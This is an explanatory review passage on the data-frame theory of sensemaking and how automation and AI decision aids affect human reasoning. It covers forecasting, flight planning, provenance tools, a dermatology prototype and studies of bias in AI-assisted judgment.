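Computers can now do part of the work of an interceptor or an analyst, but Klein, Moon and Hoffman warned in 2006 that this could make sensemaking worse. They were concerned about data fusion, in which software combines many readings into a single picture, and about programs that generate hypotheses for people to consider. Both are meant to protect people from too much information. But fusion can hide the readings that would have made someone doubt the picture, and a person who receives a ready-made explanation may stop looking for their own.

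Their example was weather forecasting, where skilled forecasters often study the observations and form their own idea of the weather before they look at the computer's forecast. They can then notice where the computer's forecast differs from their expectations and ask why. Fusion is a particular risk here because a program that draws smooth pressure lines through scattered readings may remove an odd value that marks a developing storm. As early as 1977, the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", his name for the habit of passing on computer forecasts with little thought.

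The forecasters' preference does not prove that their forecasts are better as a result. Experiments on flight planning by Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton in the 1990s provide firmer support. They asked airline dispatchers and pilots to plan routes around bad weather with different versions of a planning program. Participants were more likely to accept a poor route when the program recommended it at the outset than when they had to explore the options themselves. The recommendation seems to have affected how they judged the evidence, as an early anchor would.

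The argument is stronger against some kinds of automation than others. The signals analyst relies on a direction finder to fuse several bearings into one position, and would gain little from repeating the geometry. Fusion does the most harm when it discards detail that could have changed someone's mind and that nobody can recover. A display that lets people return to the original readings avoids much of this problem.

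The theory also suggests a more ambitious tool that would record the anchors each frame rests on. If a source later withdrew a report, the tool could list every conclusion that depended on it. The Ariane analyst who relied on an article from the day after the explosion would have benefited from such a list when later reports contradicted the article. In *Analytic Provenance for Sensemaking*, Xu, Attfield and colleagues propose keeping a history of the data and reasoning behind a conclusion, so that people could reflect on an analysis while it is still under way. However, someone has to enter the reasoning, which busy analysts tend not to do.

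### Inferring frames from clicks

A program might be able to fill in this record by itself if it could detect from a person's searches and clicks when they were elaborating a frame or questioning it. To train such a program, researchers need examples in which they know what the person was thinking.

Pontis and Blandford's study of researchers looking for influential academics shows how much work it takes to code behavior using the theory. Two people independently coded the think-aloud transcripts together with the screen recordings, then resolved their differences. Activities often overlapped, which sometimes made them hard to separate. Three of the theory's activities never appeared: inferring new relationships, tracking anomalies and seeking a new frame. Pontis and Blandford also had to add activities, such as choosing among candidates, because the original model has no point at which a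 person finishes.

They mapped how two participants searched for influential chemists. A master's student shortlisted six names after looking at six pieces of information. An experienced researcher examined 15, discarded many, and checked whether her sources were credible before she would consider a name. Neither knew much about chemistry, so knowledge of the subject cannot explain the difference. The two seem to have used different strategies. Klein's group said it found no such difference between experts and novices, but two people are too few to settle whether one exists.

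In *Using Machine Learning to Infer Reasoning Provenance from User Interaction Log Data* (2017), Kodagoda, Pontis and colleagues used coding of this kind to train a program to match users' logged actions with the data-frame activities that human coders had assigned. They ran two studies of similar intelligence analysis tasks, one in which participants used an ordinary web browser and word processor, and one in which they used INVISQUE, an experimental system for searching and arranging documents. The program's accuracy was significantly better than chance for at least one of the studies, and it compared reasonably well with a published method of reconstructing people's reasoning by hand.

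Analysts would need a tool that does much better than chance. Other researchers tried an easier problem, detecting only when a person's behaviour changed. They used eye tracking and mouse movements in a cybersecurity task and reported a preliminary accuracy of 70%. But behaviour can change without a change of frame. Someone who opens a new document may be elaborating a frame, doubting it or just following a link, and the log looks the same in each case.

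Lycett and Marshan (2016), in *Capturing Sensemaking Pattern during Data Analysis*, planned to build a library of frames from the logs. Each entry would record the analyst's question, the important cues, the hypotheses, the findings and whether the analysis had succeeded. An analyst with a new problem could then look up how colleagues had approached a similar one. They chose student recruitment at British universities as the test case, but had only prepared the data when they described the plan. A library like this would give novices access to more frames, as the signals analyst's tables do. It could also lead everyone to start from the same frame, and it would help least with a problem nobody had met before.

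### Tools built on newer AI

The programs that Klein, Moon and Hoffman had in mind could generate hypotheses only in narrow fields. Language models can write on almost any subject, so the warning is now relevant to far more people. An article published by the CIA (2026) describes generative AI as a "synthetic cognitive agent" that can form hypotheses, summarise, find patterns and construct narratives, which is much of what the agency's analysts do.

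Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, have used the data-frame theory most directly to design an AI tool, though theirs is an image classifier for diagnosing skin cancer and not a language model. They first turned the theory into a procedure:

1. Extract evidence from the raw information available at time t: E(t) = f(I(t)).
2. Retrieve the set of hypotheses that this evidence suggests: H(t) = r(E(t)).
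3. Score each hypothesis from 0 to 1 by how well it explains the evidence.
4. Accept the best hypothesis if its score reaches a threshold, δ. Otherwise, look for more evidence, more hypotheses or both, and score them again.

The threshold gives the theory an exact but questionable stopping rule. If δ is .70, the procedure accepts a diagnosis that scores .75 even when a rival scores .74. The first step also omits half the theory, because the evidence depends only on the raw information, not on the hypotheses. In the data-frame theory, a doctor who suspects melanoma looks at the image differently.

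The prototype puts some of this back by letting the doctor intervene. The program lists the features it has detected in a skin image and shows where they are. A doctor can correct a feature or mark a suspicious area, and the program updates its list of diagnoses. It shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis and distinguishes features the doctor has confirmed from those only the program has detected. This is a thoughtful answer to the complaint about hidden data, but Zheng and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and had not yet tested it with dermatologists.

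*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. After exclusions, 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present in a text. Each was randomly assigned to one of five conditions: no AI, a yes-or-no recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a way to explore alternatives, or evidence to explore without a recommendation.

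The experiment measured more than accuracy. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell texts with the theme from texts without it. The criterion, c, is how readily the person says yes:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of texts with the theme in which the person reports it, F is the share of texts without the theme in which the person reports it anyway, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve.

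| | H | F | Accuracy, if half the texts have the theme | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | .90 | .30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| User B | .70 | .10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

A and B are equally good at the task, but A sees the theme too often and B misses it too often. As the study's title indicates, performance was similar under the different designs, but bias differed. An organisation that checked only its analysts' accuracy would therefore miss the tool's effect on bias. The task was far simpler than diagnosing a patient, and the participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to experts.

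Other designs make the user commit to an interpretation first. *Narrative Scaffolding* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an analyst writes a sentence about what the data might show, and the program responds with matching charts. It links each sentence to its evidence and tracks questions the analyst has not answered. Analysts seem to need such a record, since 44 of the 48 data practitioners surveyed for the paper said that their reasoning often went unrecorded. One remembered conclusions "but not the reasoning that led me there".

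In an experiment, 20 people used both this system and a more conventional AI tool that only responded to requests. With the new system they explored more widely, reflected more deeply and produced narratives that were easier to defend. This is consistent with the forecasters' habit of forming a view before consulting the machine. But both tools used AI, so the experiment did not test whether people would have reasoned better without AI.

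The timing of an AI's suggestions may matter as much as their content. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026), a paper on teams of researchers who interpret interviews, notes that analysts resist structure from an AI early on but welcome it later as a check. It warns that confident, polished output discourages slow discussion. It proposes linking every theme a model suggests to the quotations behind it, so that team members can examine the same evidence instead of each reporting what the model told them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference* (2025) began with a similar worry about persuasive AI, but found that a group kept inquiring and did not defer to it. The AI asked questions and offered tentative hypotheses, as a detective would. The group had to correct the AI's imperfect drafts, and members criticised it more freely than they might have criticised one another.

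The 2006 warning has held up in part. People can still adopt a machine's interpretation too easily, and the sources behind a fluent paragraph are at least as hard to see as those behind a smoothed weather map. But people don't inevitably become passive. Whether they do seems to depend on when the machine offers an interpretation and whether they can see the evidence for it. The experiments so far are small or use simple tasks. Comparisons with beginners are of limited help because the warning was mainly about experts losing their own understanding of a situation. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026), for example, compares language models' analyses of crime mysteries with those of novice crowd workers.

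Klein, Moon and Hoffman also underestimated what a machine's hypotheses could add. Many of the failures in the theory's evidence, such as those involving the Afghan governor and the misdiagnosed heart patients, happened because people never thought of the right explanation. A program could help by listing a few neglected possibilities after people had formed their own view, provided they were still willing to look for evidence to distinguish the possibilities.
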